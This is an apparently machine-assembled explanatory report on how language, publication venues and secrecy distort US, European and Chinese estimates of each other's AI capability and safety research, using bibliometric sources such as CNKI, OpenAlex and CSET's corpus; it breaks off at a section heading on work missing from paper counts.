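# How language and publication barriers bias US, European and Chinese estimates of each other's AI capability and safety work

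## What does judging another country's AI from outside involve?

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI systems. Governments, companies and researchers in both countries and in Europe want to know how good foreign systems are and how seriously their developers take the risks. The answers influence export controls, research budgets and the prospects for agreements on AI. Most published estimates rely on open-source intelligence, meaning analysis of publicly available material, which gives only a partial view of another country's work. Analysts in Washington and Brussels read Chinese papers and government documents and test Chinese models, and analysts in Beijing do much the same with American ones.

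Outsiders are estimating two things, frontier capability and AI safety work, and a country may do well on one and badly on the other. Frontier capability is what a country's frontier models can do, meaning its general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Analysts often express it as a capability gap, the difference in ability between two countries' best models, stated in months of lag. AI safety work is research, testing, standards and company practice meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Its boundaries vary between sources, and the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) blurs them further because it covers both "safety" and "security".

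### What outsiders can look at

The best evidence of capability is the model itself. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and test it directly, and Chinese companies have released many such models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had the largest model ecosystem on the sharing site Hugging Face, with over 100,000 derivative models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. But outsiders can test only the models a company chooses to release, and it may have stronger ones in house. The technical reports that accompany new models help explain how developers built them, but companies also choose what to include in those reports.

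Other evidence is more indirect. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposal that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Such requests show what a military wants to buy, which may differ from what it has. Job advertisements have a similar weakness. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites a posting in which the Chinese company Z.ai says it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. As Epoch AI points out, the posting doesn't show how close the company is to doing without foreign chips. Judging that would require figures on the company's computing power and how it uses it.

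Papers are the easiest evidence to count, but they are perhaps also the easiest to misread. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that research output is not the same as technology leadership, especially in fields where companies or militaries dominate and publish less. Frontier AI is now such a field. Even published papers leave things out. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, suspected that training a model on human feedback takes a lot of engineering know-how that a reader could hardly get from a paper alone. He was explaining why Chinese laboratories had not yet matched ChatGPT, in a 2023 interview titled *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*.

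Safety work is harder to inspect from outside than a model that can be downloaded. An outsider can check whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but cannot see what tests the company ran before release or whether a bad result would have delayed it. For that, outsiders rely on papers, company reports, official documents and conversations, which do not always agree. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, collected Chinese safety papers and preprints and found growing attention to frontier risks such as power-seeking models and chemical or biological misuse. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which gives observers' impressions from China's main AI conference, describes regulators as still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content, and much less with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Both accounts can be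 right, because one describes researchers and the other officials, so an analyst with only one of them would misjudge Chinese AI safety as a whole.

### Where Chinese AI work appears

Five kinds of outlet matter most:

- arXiv is a free online server where researchers post papers, nearly always in English and often before peer review.
- International conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, publish peer-reviewed papers in English; China's share of the papers at 13 top AI conferences grew from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, by CSET's count.
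- Chinese-language journals reach most of their readers through CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the largest database of Chinese-language journals, theses and conference papers.
- WeChat public accounts, which work like blogs inside China's dominant messaging app, carry laboratory announcements, interviews and technology journalism.
- Standards bodies, such as the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, issue the technical requirements that AI companies in China are expected to meet.

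Foreign analysts follow the first two closely and the others unevenly. CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), runs a service called Scout that summarises articles from about a dozen Chinese sources, including the technology sites 36kr and Leiphone. According to ETO's *Documentation*, news from these outlets often reaches English-language media late and with details missing, or not at all. Scout's editors choose the articles, software drafts the summaries, and ETO advises against using them to draw conclusions about views in China as a whole.

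### Three barriers

Language is a barrier when an analyst can obtain a document but cannot read it. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, produced a research report on AI safety and security governance. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding gave the key takeaways in English and asked for volunteers to help translate the rest. The report was public and CAICT is well known, but English readers still needed someone to translate it. Machine translation has lowered this barrier considerably, though it introduces some errors.

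A local venue is a barrier when work appears where foreigners do not look, whatever language it is in. Zhou Zhihua, a professor at Nanjing University who leads one of China's top AI teams, argued that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a near equivalent of artificial general intelligence. The argument ran in a publication of the China Computer Federation, and Ding later featured it in the newsletter. A Western reader who followed only arXiv and the big conferences would have missed a prominent Chinese scientist taking a position that many in the West assumed no one in China held. (The piece was in Chinese as well, so two barriers were at work.)

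Politics can push work towards local venues. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS released a handbook that linked to a US Treasury sanctions search tool, and researchers feared that it would shut out many Chinese institutions. The organisers apologised on 27 March and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). That same day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding attendance at NeurIPS 2026. Under its *Statement* (2026), CAST will redirect the money to domestic conferences, or to international ones that respect the rights of Chinese scholars, and will no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. CAST kept to this after the apology, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The rule covers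 one funder and one year's conference, so it may not move many papers. It was not meant to hide research, but any papers it does move will be harder for foreigners to find.

Secrecy is a barrier when information is not public in any language, and it can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates. When the Chinese model Wu Dao 2.0 appeared in 2021, many Western observers took it as a sign that China was pulling ahead. Two years later, Ding noted that its makers had released no paper and no public interface for outsiders to try, and that nobody talked about it any more. The lack of evidence had helped the overestimate survive. The shock over the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, by contrast, followed an underestimate.

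The barriers call for different remedies. A translator helps with the CAICT report and does nothing for Wu Dao 2.0.

### Bias, coverage and the observation chain

Any estimate contains random error. A program that sorts papers by topic will wrongly include some and wrongly leave out others, but if the two kinds of mistake are equally common, they tend to cancel out as the number of papers grows. Bias is error that runs in one direction, and adding more data of the same kind does not reduce it. An analyst who searches only in English, for example, will miss Chinese-language work however many papers the search returns.

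For anything that one can count, such as safety papers, a simple chain describes what happens between the work and the estimate:

**observed output = true output × share published × share indexed × share recognised as relevant**

Multiplied together, the three shares give the coverage, the fraction of a country's real output that a given database or analyst can see.

Research can be lost at each step. According to ETO's *Documentation*, CSET's merged corpus of more than 280 million scholarly articles contains only research that has been publicly released and picked up by one of its sources. Language and venue both affect what gets indexed. The country counts in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) include only publications with an English title or abstract, and the underlying sources omit many Chinese journals. The last step depends on how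 the topic is defined. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes a program that learned to identify safety papers with the help of keyword rules. ETO ran it only on the English-language AI articles in the corpus, so it identified no safety papers in Chinese, even those the corpus contained.

An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose countries A and B each produce 1,000 safety studies, publish 80% of them, and have 90% of the indexed ones recognised as relevant. The database indexes 90% of what A publishes but only 50% of what B publishes. The analyst then sees 648 studies from A and 360 from B, and concludes that A does 1.8 times as much. Had the database indexed 50% for both, the analyst would have seen 360 from each. Both totals would have been far too low, and the comparison would still have been right. In general:

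**observed ratio = true ratio × (coverage of A ÷ coverage of B)**

A comparison of two countries is biased only when their overall coverage differs, and a low share at one step can offset a high share at another. Multiplying both countries' output by ten would leave the false ratio of 1.8 unchanged. Changes in coverage can also distort trends. ETO reports in the notes to its Research Almanac that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data increasingly difficult to get, and a resulting fall in coverage can look like a fall in research.

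Differences in method can change which country appears to be ahead. CSET compared its own figures for highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). In machine learning, ASPI had China in the lead and CSET had the United States. The two groups used different databases and different ways of finding relevant papers. Both counted a paper as highly cited if it ranked in the top tenth by citations, but CSET ranked papers within their subject fields, while ASPI ranked them among the papers its keyword searches had found for its technology areas. CSET also counted a joint US–Chinese paper once in full for each country, while ASPI split the credit. The comparison cannot show which of these four differences reversed the ranking. Broader Chinese coverage does not appear to be the explanation, since only CSET's corpus included CNKI, and CSET put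 China behind.

A country's frontier AI capability depends on its best model, so overlooking one unreleased system can distort an outsider's estimate more than overlooking a thousand papers.

### Who reads whom

People who write about Chinese AI often say that Chinese researchers read English while few Western researchers read Chinese. The host of a 2021 McKinsey Global Institute podcast compared this to a one-way mirror. The claim is plausible, but for a long time people mostly asserted it. No one seems to have measured reading directly, though there is decent evidence on what Chinese scientists write, whom they cite and who studies where.

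Many Chinese scientists write in English. Li, Zheng and Ni (2024), in *The anglicization of science in China*, examined 2.2 million publications from projects funded by China's main natural science foundation and found that 66.2% were in English. The share rose from 53.4% in 2010 to 80.3% in 2020. Part of that rise comes from the sample, which follows projects that began between 2010 and 2015. Researchers tend to publish more in English late in a project, and by 2020 only late-stage projects were left. Still, at every stage, papers from newer projects were more often in English than papers from older ones. In the information sciences, which include most computer science, 92.7% of conference papers were in English. Chinese universities had long required papers in indexed journals, most of them in English, for degrees and promotion. Since 2020 the government has encouraged publication in Chinese,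 but that change is too recent to show in these data.

Judging by their titles, only about 3% of the Chinese-language papers had a close match in English from the same project. A foreigner who assumes that the English papers cover the same work will usually be wrong.

The best evidence for the asymmetry itself comes from citations. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million publications in all fields from 2000 to 2022. Chinese papers had a far stronger tendency to cite American work than the reverse, and American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. The paper uses "bias" in a narrower sense, for an unjustified direct effect of the country itself. AI patents show a similar pattern. According to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), Chinese AI patents cite American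 patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less than other American patents do.

Language cannot be the whole cause of the imbalance, because it persists where everyone writes in English. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) studied NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. Chinese papers made up 34% of their dataset but received only 9% of American citations. American papers made up 60% and received 34% of Chinese citations, so both groups under-cited each other, but American authors did so much more. European authors' citation patterns resembled those of American authors. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because Zhao and colleagues had to drop 43% of the papers for lack of author information, and many of the works cited were older and so less likely to be Chinese. They attributed the divide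 partly to different research interests and partly to separate social circles. One prominent professor had publicly advised students to skip talks by Chinese authors.

Student numbers give a rough idea of how many people on each side can read the other's language. The United States had 265,919 Chinese students in 2024–25, according to an Institute of International Education figure cited in Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Speaks with South China Morning Post on Drop in Number* (2025). Fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, most of them undergraduates on short programmes, down from 11,000 in 2019, according to USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026). The resulting ratio of more than 130 to one overstates the shortage of people in the United States who can read Chinese, since many Americans learn the language in Taiwan and many researchers in American laboratories grew up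 in China. But those people may not be the ones writing the assessments. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Lost in Translation* says that many of the analysts who inform US policy on China are not proficient in Chinese.

Chinese developers follow American AI closely. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians who built their models with the American coding tool Claude Code, even though it is blocked in China, and one who wrote the prompts in English. A Chinese analyst who reads English can overcome the language barrier and usually the venue barrier too, because American researchers publish mainly in international venues. Secrecy remains a barrier, since the leading American companies do not let outsiders download their best models.

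## How much Chinese AI research do English-language databases miss?

English-language databases may miss half or more of the AI papers that Chinese institutions publish, but probably miss very few of those that appear at the leading machine learning conferences. Both estimates are rough because nobody outside China has a complete list of Chinese AI papers to check against. Researchers instead compare international databases with Chinese ones, or see how a count changes when it no longer includes a Chinese source.

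### How a country count is made

Many comparisons of national AI research rely on CSET's merged corpus, now called the Merged Academic Corpus, which supplies data for ETO's tools and the AI publication chart at Our World in Data. Chinese-language work can drop out at several points as ETO's software turns raw records into a count for each country, a process ETO documents.

The software first collects records from The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work run by a non-profit. ETO believes that together these five sources cover the large majority of research published in English. But many Chinese papers appear only in China-based journals that none of the five includes. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these journals better, and as late as 2023 its sources included CNKI. ETO and many other organisations outside China have since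 lost access to it.

Next, the software removes duplicates, treating two records as the same paper if they share, for example, a title and a publication year. But a Chinese article may have a Chinese title in one source and an English title in another, in which case the software must match them on other details, which are often missing. When it fails, it counts the paper twice, which makes Chinese output look larger. Most of the other errors make it look smaller.

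The software then works out which countries the authors' institutions are in. A paper with no known institution isn't counted for any country, and 21% of the articles in the corpus have no author data. Chinese-language papers are especially likely to have gaps. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined 1.5 million articles from Chinese-language journals in OpenAlex and found that only 68% had any affiliation text. Many records listed only the first author, so the countries of any co-authors would be lost. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, new software for identifying institutions added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and lowered some publication counts by correcting wrong affiliations.

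Finally, CSET uses a classifier to identify the AI papers. Authors on arXiv tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags, so CSET trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of those papers. It then ran the model on the rest of the corpus from 2010 onwards, leaving out papers with no English title or abstract because translating them would cost too much. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reports that, in a test on arXiv papers, the classifier caught 87% of the AI papers and 89% of the papers it selected were about AI. CSET had no such expert labels for the rest of the corpus, so the classifier's accuracy on, for example, the English abstract of a Chinese engineering paper is unknown.

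Losing CNKI probably accounts for much more of the missing Chinese work than running the classifier in English. Using data from 2023, when the corpus still included CNKI, Schoeberl and colleagues also searched with keywords in both languages. Of the AI papers they found, 26% had a Chinese title or abstract, but 96% had an English one. At most 4% had no English text, so roughly 85% of the papers with Chinese text also had English text. The keyword list may have inflated this figure, because it contained 104 English terms and only 35 Chinese ones. Still, most Chinese AI papers seem to include enough English for the classifier to work on, if the database has a record of them.

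In November 2025, Our World in Data described its chart as covering "English- and Chinese-language" publications. By April 2026, it had replaced that description with its current warning about missing Chinese work. Readers can easily miss a change like this, and anyone who had saved the older description would have had the wrong idea of what the numbers included.

Losing CNKI affects almost only China, so it biases comparisons between countries more than other losses do. When ETO removed Web of Science, one of the two main commercial databases of scholarly papers, it lost about 7% of its publications, but it found the loss fairly even across regions and fields, so country comparisons hardly changed.

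### The false boom and collapse in OpenAlex

An unstable Chinese source can distort a database's publication trends, as OpenAlex shows. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), Zheng, Miao and colleagues investigated OpenAlex's count of English-language papers from China, which grew fast enough after 2000 to reach the American level by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016. The two main commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, show steady growth for both countries over the same years.

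Zheng and colleagues used a June 2024 copy of OpenAlex, keeping about 43 million papers labelled as English from the ten most productive countries. They considered whether OpenAlex had mistakenly assigned foreign institutions to China and later corrected the error. They found 301 institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, checked the 50 largest by hand and confirmed that all 50 were in China.

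The other explanation, a change in sources, fitted much better. Journals that were in the data for 2011 but missing in 2016 had supplied about 41% of China's papers in 2011, and 92% of those papers had come from CNKI. CNKI supplied around 60–70% of the Chinese papers in the data from 2003 to 2011, but only 34.7% in 2014 and 1.6% in 2016. When the team removed the CNKI papers, both the boom and the collapse disappeared.

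Zheng and colleagues checked a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English, 100 from each of seven years, and found that 99% were in Chinese and so did not belong in an English-language count. OpenAlex identified a paper's language from its title and abstract, and Chinese papers often have English versions of both. As a result, China's supposedly English output included many Chinese-language papers up to 2011, while the American figure had no comparable addition. These papers then disappeared from the count. If a source that supplies 65% of a count disappears, the remaining output has to nearly triple to keep the total from falling.

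The graph wrongly suggests both that China had caught up with the United States in English-language science by 2011 and that it then went into a long slump. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI's tighter restrictions on overseas users cut off the supply of data, though their evidence is circumstantial.

The same break could affect any long-run comparison built on OpenAlex, such as *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which describes a marked decline in the American and European shares of AI publications. The decline may well be real, but the timing of China's rise in these comparisons depends on how the analyst handles the CNKI papers. Zheng and colleagues suggest filtering them out by web address. This makes the trend more trustworthy, but it leaves out most of the Chinese-language literature in every year.

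Since 2016, OpenAlex's figures for English-language papers from China have been almost identical to those from Web of Science and Scopus. But all three databases now omit much of the same work, so their agreement can make their coverage look more complete than it is.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much Chinese-language research OpenAlex covers by comparing it with Wanfang, a Chinese database company where one of the researchers works. They used Peking University Library's list of 1,987 core Chinese journals in all fields. OpenAlex had 734 of the journals, or 37%, and only 24% of the articles in those 734. If the missing journals publish about as much as the others, OpenAlex has roughly a tenth of the articles in China's core journals. More than 94% of the articles it did have came from its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, which closed in 2021. Coverage is therefore worse for recent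 years, when most AI research appeared.

### Counting with and without CNKI

*Counting AI Research*, a 2022 CSET data brief by Daniel Chou, presents trends in AI publications both with and without CNKI. CSET's corpus at the time combined CNKI with five mainly English-language sources. CSET had added CNKI because policymakers who look only at English-language sources get a narrower view of Chinese research.

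The later figures from Schoeberl and colleagues set an upper limit on the difference. In their keyword search, 44% of AI papers had an author at a Chinese institution, 13% had one at an American institution, and 26% had Chinese text. Suppose every paper with Chinese text came from a Chinese institution and was available only through CNKI. Without CNKI, 74 of every 100 papers would remain, 18 of them Chinese and 13 American. China's share would fall from 44% to 24%, and the ratio of Chinese to American papers would fall from 3.4 to 1.4. The papers CSET's classifier selected give nearly the same result, with China's share falling from 38% to 23%.

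The real loss should be smaller, because other databases hold some of the same papers. But Schoeberl and colleagues looked only at papers that cite, or are cited by, another paper in the corpus, which probably excluded many obscure Chinese articles. Within their data, losing CNKI could hide up to half or somewhat more of China's AI papers, and China would still have more papers than the United States.

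How AI papers are defined can affect estimates of China's share as much as which sources are searched. Schoeberl and colleagues tried four ways of finding AI papers in the same corpus. China's share ranged from 35% to 44%, while the American share stayed at 13–14%. About 5 million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only 595,000 counted under all four. China's share was highest with the keyword search, which may have picked up applied papers that the other methods missed or papers that merely mention a technique. It is impossible to tell which without expert labels.

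Totals differ even more between organisations. The research technology company Digital Science found 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, according to UKSG's *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. CSET's classifier identified 2.7 million from 2010 onwards, or around 200,000 a year. Combining a Chinese total from one such source with a world total from another would therefore be misleading.

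### "Machine learning" in two languages

Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, used English-language searches of Scopus to trace AI publications over almost 60 years. They ran one comparison to see what those searches might be missing. A search for "machine learning" in Scopus found 4,365 papers from Chinese institutions, while a search for the Chinese equivalent, *jiqi xuexi* (机器学习), in CNKI found 10,733 results.

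If no paper appears in both databases, the total is 15,098 and Scopus holds 29% of it:

**4,365 ÷ (4,365 + 10,733) = 0.29**

If every Scopus paper also appears in CNKI, the total is 10,733 papers and Scopus holds 41% of them. The true share is probably close to the lower figure, because Li and colleagues found very little overlap between Chinese-language papers and English ones from the same projects.

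Raw search hits are weak evidence, however, and Ish and colleagues took theirs only as a sign that the English and Chinese literatures were roughly equal in size. Part of the difference in hits may come from theses, which CNKI includes and Scopus does not. Searches also return papers that only mention the search term. Ish and colleagues found psychology papers in their results for "transfer learning", and worried that "logistic regression" would bring in papers from any field that uses statistics.

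Keyword searches also miss many papers. When Schoeberl and colleagues tested CSET's English keywords on papers from 13 top AI conferences, the keywords matched only half of them. If Chinese authors write "machine learning" in their abstracts more or less often than English-language authors do, the comparison is off by an unknown amount. A search run on one day in August 2019 is also weak evidence about the literature since then.

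Even a rough estimate of how much Chinese research a database covers can change the year in which China appears to have overtaken the United States. Ish and colleagues found that China's AI output in Scopus passed that of the United States in about mid-2008. Before then, by their fitted curves, Chinese output was growing by about 34% a year and American output by about 11%. If counting Chinese-language papers had doubled China's total throughout that period, China would have drawn level almost four years earlier, around the end of 2004. If Scopus covered only 29% of China's output, the date would be about the start of 2002. This is only arithmetic on an old dataset, but many reports on AI competition base their conclusions on the year in which one country overtook another.

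### What citations can and cannot correct

There are so many Chinese-language papers that they made a large difference to one estimate of China's scientific output, even after a discount for their lower citation rate. *Bigger Than You Thought* (Xie and Freeman, 2018) estimated that they receive about a fifth as many citations as papers in Scopus, which are mostly in English. It counted each one as a fifth of a Scopus paper and put China's share of the world's scientific papers at 36%. This discount allows for the objection that many of the missing papers may be poor and that analysts should count influential work.

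China had 18.6% of Scopus papers in 2016 when counted by authors' addresses alone, according to NBER's *Measuring the Explosive Growth in Chinese Research* (2018). Language accounts for only part of the difference between this count and Xie and Freeman's broader one, which also includes papers by Chinese researchers working abroad. Their figures cover the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, and the shares for AI could be quite different.

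Citations have a bias of their own. Researchers everywhere tend to cite work from their own country, and economists call this home bias. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured it for 3.75 million articles that appeared in 461 top English-language journals between 2000 and 2021. A big country will naturally receive many citations from home, so they subtracted the share that its size would predict:

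**home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of world publications**

Chinese papers received 57.2% of their citations from China, against a predicted share of about 15%. This home bias of 42 percentage points was the largest of any major country, compared with 16 points for the United States. When Qiu and colleagues scaled each country's home citations down to the predicted level, China's total fell from 16.9 million to a little under 10 million, and it dropped from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

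That adjustment may be too harsh. Chinese researchers may cite one another because they work on the same problems or know each other's work best, and the adjustment discounts those citations along with any made out of courtesy. Qiu and colleagues found that, in countries with strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely to be on the same topic as the cited paper, which suggests that some of the excess is unrelated to content. They did not try to establish the causes, but differences in language between countries did not explain the excess in their statistical model.

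Citations from abroad have the opposite problem. In *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2025), Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay compared papers by leading chemists in China with papers of similar quality by leading chemists in other countries outside the United States. American researchers were 28% less likely to cite the Chinese papers. The gap was half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. Researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China faced no similar gap, so hostility to Chinese people is an unlikely explanation, and weak personal networks look like a better one. The study left out papers in Chinese-language journals, which almost no one outside China cites, so Qiu and colleagues think the overall gap is probably larger. China has long been strong in chemistry, and it is unknown whether the same figure applies to machine learning,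 though the lopsided citations among NeurIPS papers suggest a gap there too.

Total citations can thus make Chinese research look better than it is, while citations from American researchers can make it look worse. CSET found that Chinese researchers' output among the most cited 5% of AI papers rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019, and that these Chinese papers got 65% of their citations from within China. CSET's *Studying tech competition through research output* uses the most cited 10% instead and finds that China overtook the United States in 2016. In 2024 the two countries were nearly level in citations of AI papers in top journals, with 42.9% for the United States and 40.2% for China, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*, but these totals don't show how many citations came from within each country.

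Database gaps also distort citation counts. Zhang and colleagues found reference lists for only 7% of the Chinese-journal articles in OpenAlex, so OpenAlex usually has no record of one Chinese-language paper citing another. The missing citations remove some of the home bias, but they also hide which papers Chinese engineers use.

### Does frontier research appear in English anyway?

Many machine learning researchers would say that this matters little, because anyone with an important result publishes it in English. They are largely right about general methods, such as new model designs and training techniques. Schoeberl and colleagues found English text in 99% of arXiv papers and in 96% of papers from the 13 top AI conferences. About a quarter of the conference papers had an author at a Chinese institution. A Western analyst who reads only English can therefore learn most of what Chinese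 academics have contributed to the core of the field.

This evidence is partly circular. The conferences are on the list because an international computer science ranking rates them as the best, and a Chinese-language venue could hardly qualify. The figures therefore show that the work the international field values is in English, but not whether other valuable work exists in Chinese.

The Chinese AI research that English-language databases miss is most likely to be applied research. Coverage figures from Zhang and colleagues vary widely by field. The last column below is the product of the other two, calculated on the assumption that the missing journals publish about as many articles each as the ones OpenAlex includes.

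| Field | Core Chinese journals in OpenAlex | Articles held from those journals | Approximate share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 70% | 31% | 22% |
| Medicine and health | 64% | 19% | 12% |
| Industrial technology | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| Aerospace and aviation | 24% | 36% | 9% |
| Economics | 30% | 21% | 6% |
| Politics and law | 15% | 18% | 3% |

Chinese libraries file computing under industrial technology, along with most of engineering. An English-language search will therefore miss most of what Chinese-language journals publish on AI in factories, power grids or vehicles. This may be a serious gap, since China tends to specialise in applications. When CSET grouped highly cited AI papers by topic, China had a disproportionate share of those on computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while the United States had more of those on new deep learning algorithms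 and on AI ethics and safety. An analyst who reads only conference papers could judge China's contribution to algorithms fairly well but still underestimate how widely its engineers use AI.

The objection fails for military AI for a different reason. The aerospace row is only a rough guide, because the journal list has no military category. Much of the work may be secret, and ETO cannot tell how much never reaches open sources. Adding CNKI to a database would recover the papers that Chinese military researchers publish in Chinese journals, but not work that is never openly published.

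Policy research has the lowest coverage in the table. Chinese legal scholars and political scientists who write about AI regulation do so mostly for Chinese officials and colleagues, so they have less reason than computer scientists to publish in English. As a result, these databases contain very little of the debate among Chinese experts about how the state should govern AI. A publication count would also omit government plans and technical standards, even if it covered every Chinese journal, because they are not scholarly articles.

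## How much AI safety work is done in China, and why do counts differ?

Two counts of Chinese AI safety papers differ by a factor of about ten for roughly the same period, because one includes papers on almost anything related to safety and the other includes only papers on the risks of frontier models. Neither covers government testing, technical standards or companies' in-house work. China probably does less safety work than the United States relative to the size of its AI sector, but published figures make the difference look larger than it is.

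### The broad count

ETO's Research Almanac has the larger of the two counts. For 2019–2024, it lists 6,772 English-language AI safety articles with an author at a Chinese organisation and 11,829 with an author at an American one, about 1.75 times as many. Articles with authors in both countries count once for each.

The Almanac defines AI safety very broadly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the term has no single authoritative definition, so ETO tried to include everything "in the ballpark". The Almanac therefore counts research on whether an image classifier withstands manipulated inputs, whether a lending model is biased and how to explain a model's predictions, as well as on the risks that frontier developers worry about. The ten companies with the most articles include three Chinese firms, Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Baidu (76), and the German engineering firm Robert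 Bosch (93). OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten, although both do a great deal of safety research, so the Almanac is a poor guide to who works on the safety of frontier models.

ETO's software selects the articles, and it makes mistakes. Two numbers describe its accuracy: precision is the share of selected articles that really are about safety, and recall is the share of all safety articles in the corpus that the software finds. They give a corrected count:

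**corrected count = listed count × precision ÷ recall**

With a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%, for example, both totals would fall by about 9%, to roughly 10,800 American and 6,200 Chinese articles, and the ratio between them would not change. If the software found only 70% of the Chinese safety articles, perhaps because Chinese authors describe similar work in different words, the corrected Chinese total would instead be about 7,100.

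The gap is about the same among highly cited articles. The Almanac lists 1,643 with American authors and 916 with Chinese authors, about 14% of each country's safety articles. This is some evidence that weak papers don't inflate the Chinese total, although Chinese papers in general get an unusually large share of their citations from within China.

From 2019 to 2024, Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. If both grew at a steady yearly rate, China went from about 460 safety articles in 2019 to 2,100 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,500 to 2,500. China would then have published 85% as many as the United States in 2024, compared with 57% for the six-year total. These yearly figures are approximate because growth is rarely so even.

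Some of the apparent change may come from the data. An earlier edition of the Almanac counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30% (roughly 13,500) had American authors and 12% (roughly 5,400) had Chinese authors, a ratio of 2.5. The later edition counts about 1,700 fewer American articles, even though it covers a period one year later and the field was growing. Changes in ETO's sources, or in how it assigns articles to countries, probably explain the drop. Anyone who compared the two editions without noticing this would conclude that China had closed much of the gap in a single year.

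### Could missing Chinese articles close the gap?

Because the Almanac leaves out articles published only in Chinese, its Chinese total may be too low. If it includes every American safety article, a simple division shows how low its coverage of China would have to be for the two countries' true totals to be equal:

**6,772 ÷ 11,829 = 0.57**

If the Almanac covered 57% of Chinese articles, it would be missing about 5,100 of them, or about 840 a year. If it included only 90% of American articles, its coverage of Chinese articles would have to be about 52% for the two countries' totals to be equal. For 2024 alone, the estimates above suggest that the totals would be equal if the Almanac included 85% of Chinese articles and all American ones.

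Coverage of 57% is plausible for Chinese AI research as a whole, since losing CNKI could have hidden half or more of it. For safety research, it depends on the topic. Research on deceptive language models is in a part of machine learning where Chinese academics mostly publish in English. But a study on explaining the output of a power-grid fault detector could easily appear in a Chinese engineering journal, and ETO's definition is broad enough to include it. Chinese journals also publish work on data and content security, which falls under *anquan* but which many Western analysts would not call AI safety. Equal totals are therefore possible under ETO's definition, but unlikely for research on frontier risks.

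Even if China and the US produced equal numbers of safety papers, safety would be a smaller share of China's AI research than of America's. ETO finds that Chinese authors are less prevalent in safety research than in AI research overall, even among articles with English titles or abstracts. Figures from Schoeberl and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the gap. Even on the most pessimistic assumption about losing CNKI, their data contained 1.4 times as many Chinese AI papers as American ones, whereas the ratio for safety articles in the Almanac is only 0.57.

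Missing data could explain this only if a Chinese safety paper were about two-fifths as likely to be in the database as Chinese AI papers in general (0.57 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.41). This estimate is rough because the two sources cover different years and select papers differently. But Chinese researchers would have to publish safety work in Chinese much more often than other AI work, and nothing in the publication data suggests that they do. Safety is a small field in both countries and makes up about 2% of AI research worldwide.

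### The narrow count

Concordia AI counts only technical papers on frontier AI safety, such as methods for making a language model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. That is about 180 papers a year, less than a tenth of China's 2024 output as estimated from the Almanac.

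Concordia's July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key groups rose to 28, including 20 at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

Monthly output appears to have almost quadrupled in two years. However, the 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later ones are for single months. April may not be typical, because researchers tend to post papers in bursts before conference deadlines. The boundary of the field also shifts as more researchers work on language models and agents, because more ordinary security research becomes research on frontier systems. Still, timing alone is unlikely to explain a change this large, and the Almanac also shows fast Chinese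 growth.

Language is much less of a problem for Concordia's count, because the organisation is based in Beijing. But its reports cover only China, so they do not show how China compares with other countries. Comparing China with the US would require applying the same criteria to American papers.

### Work that does not appear in paper counts

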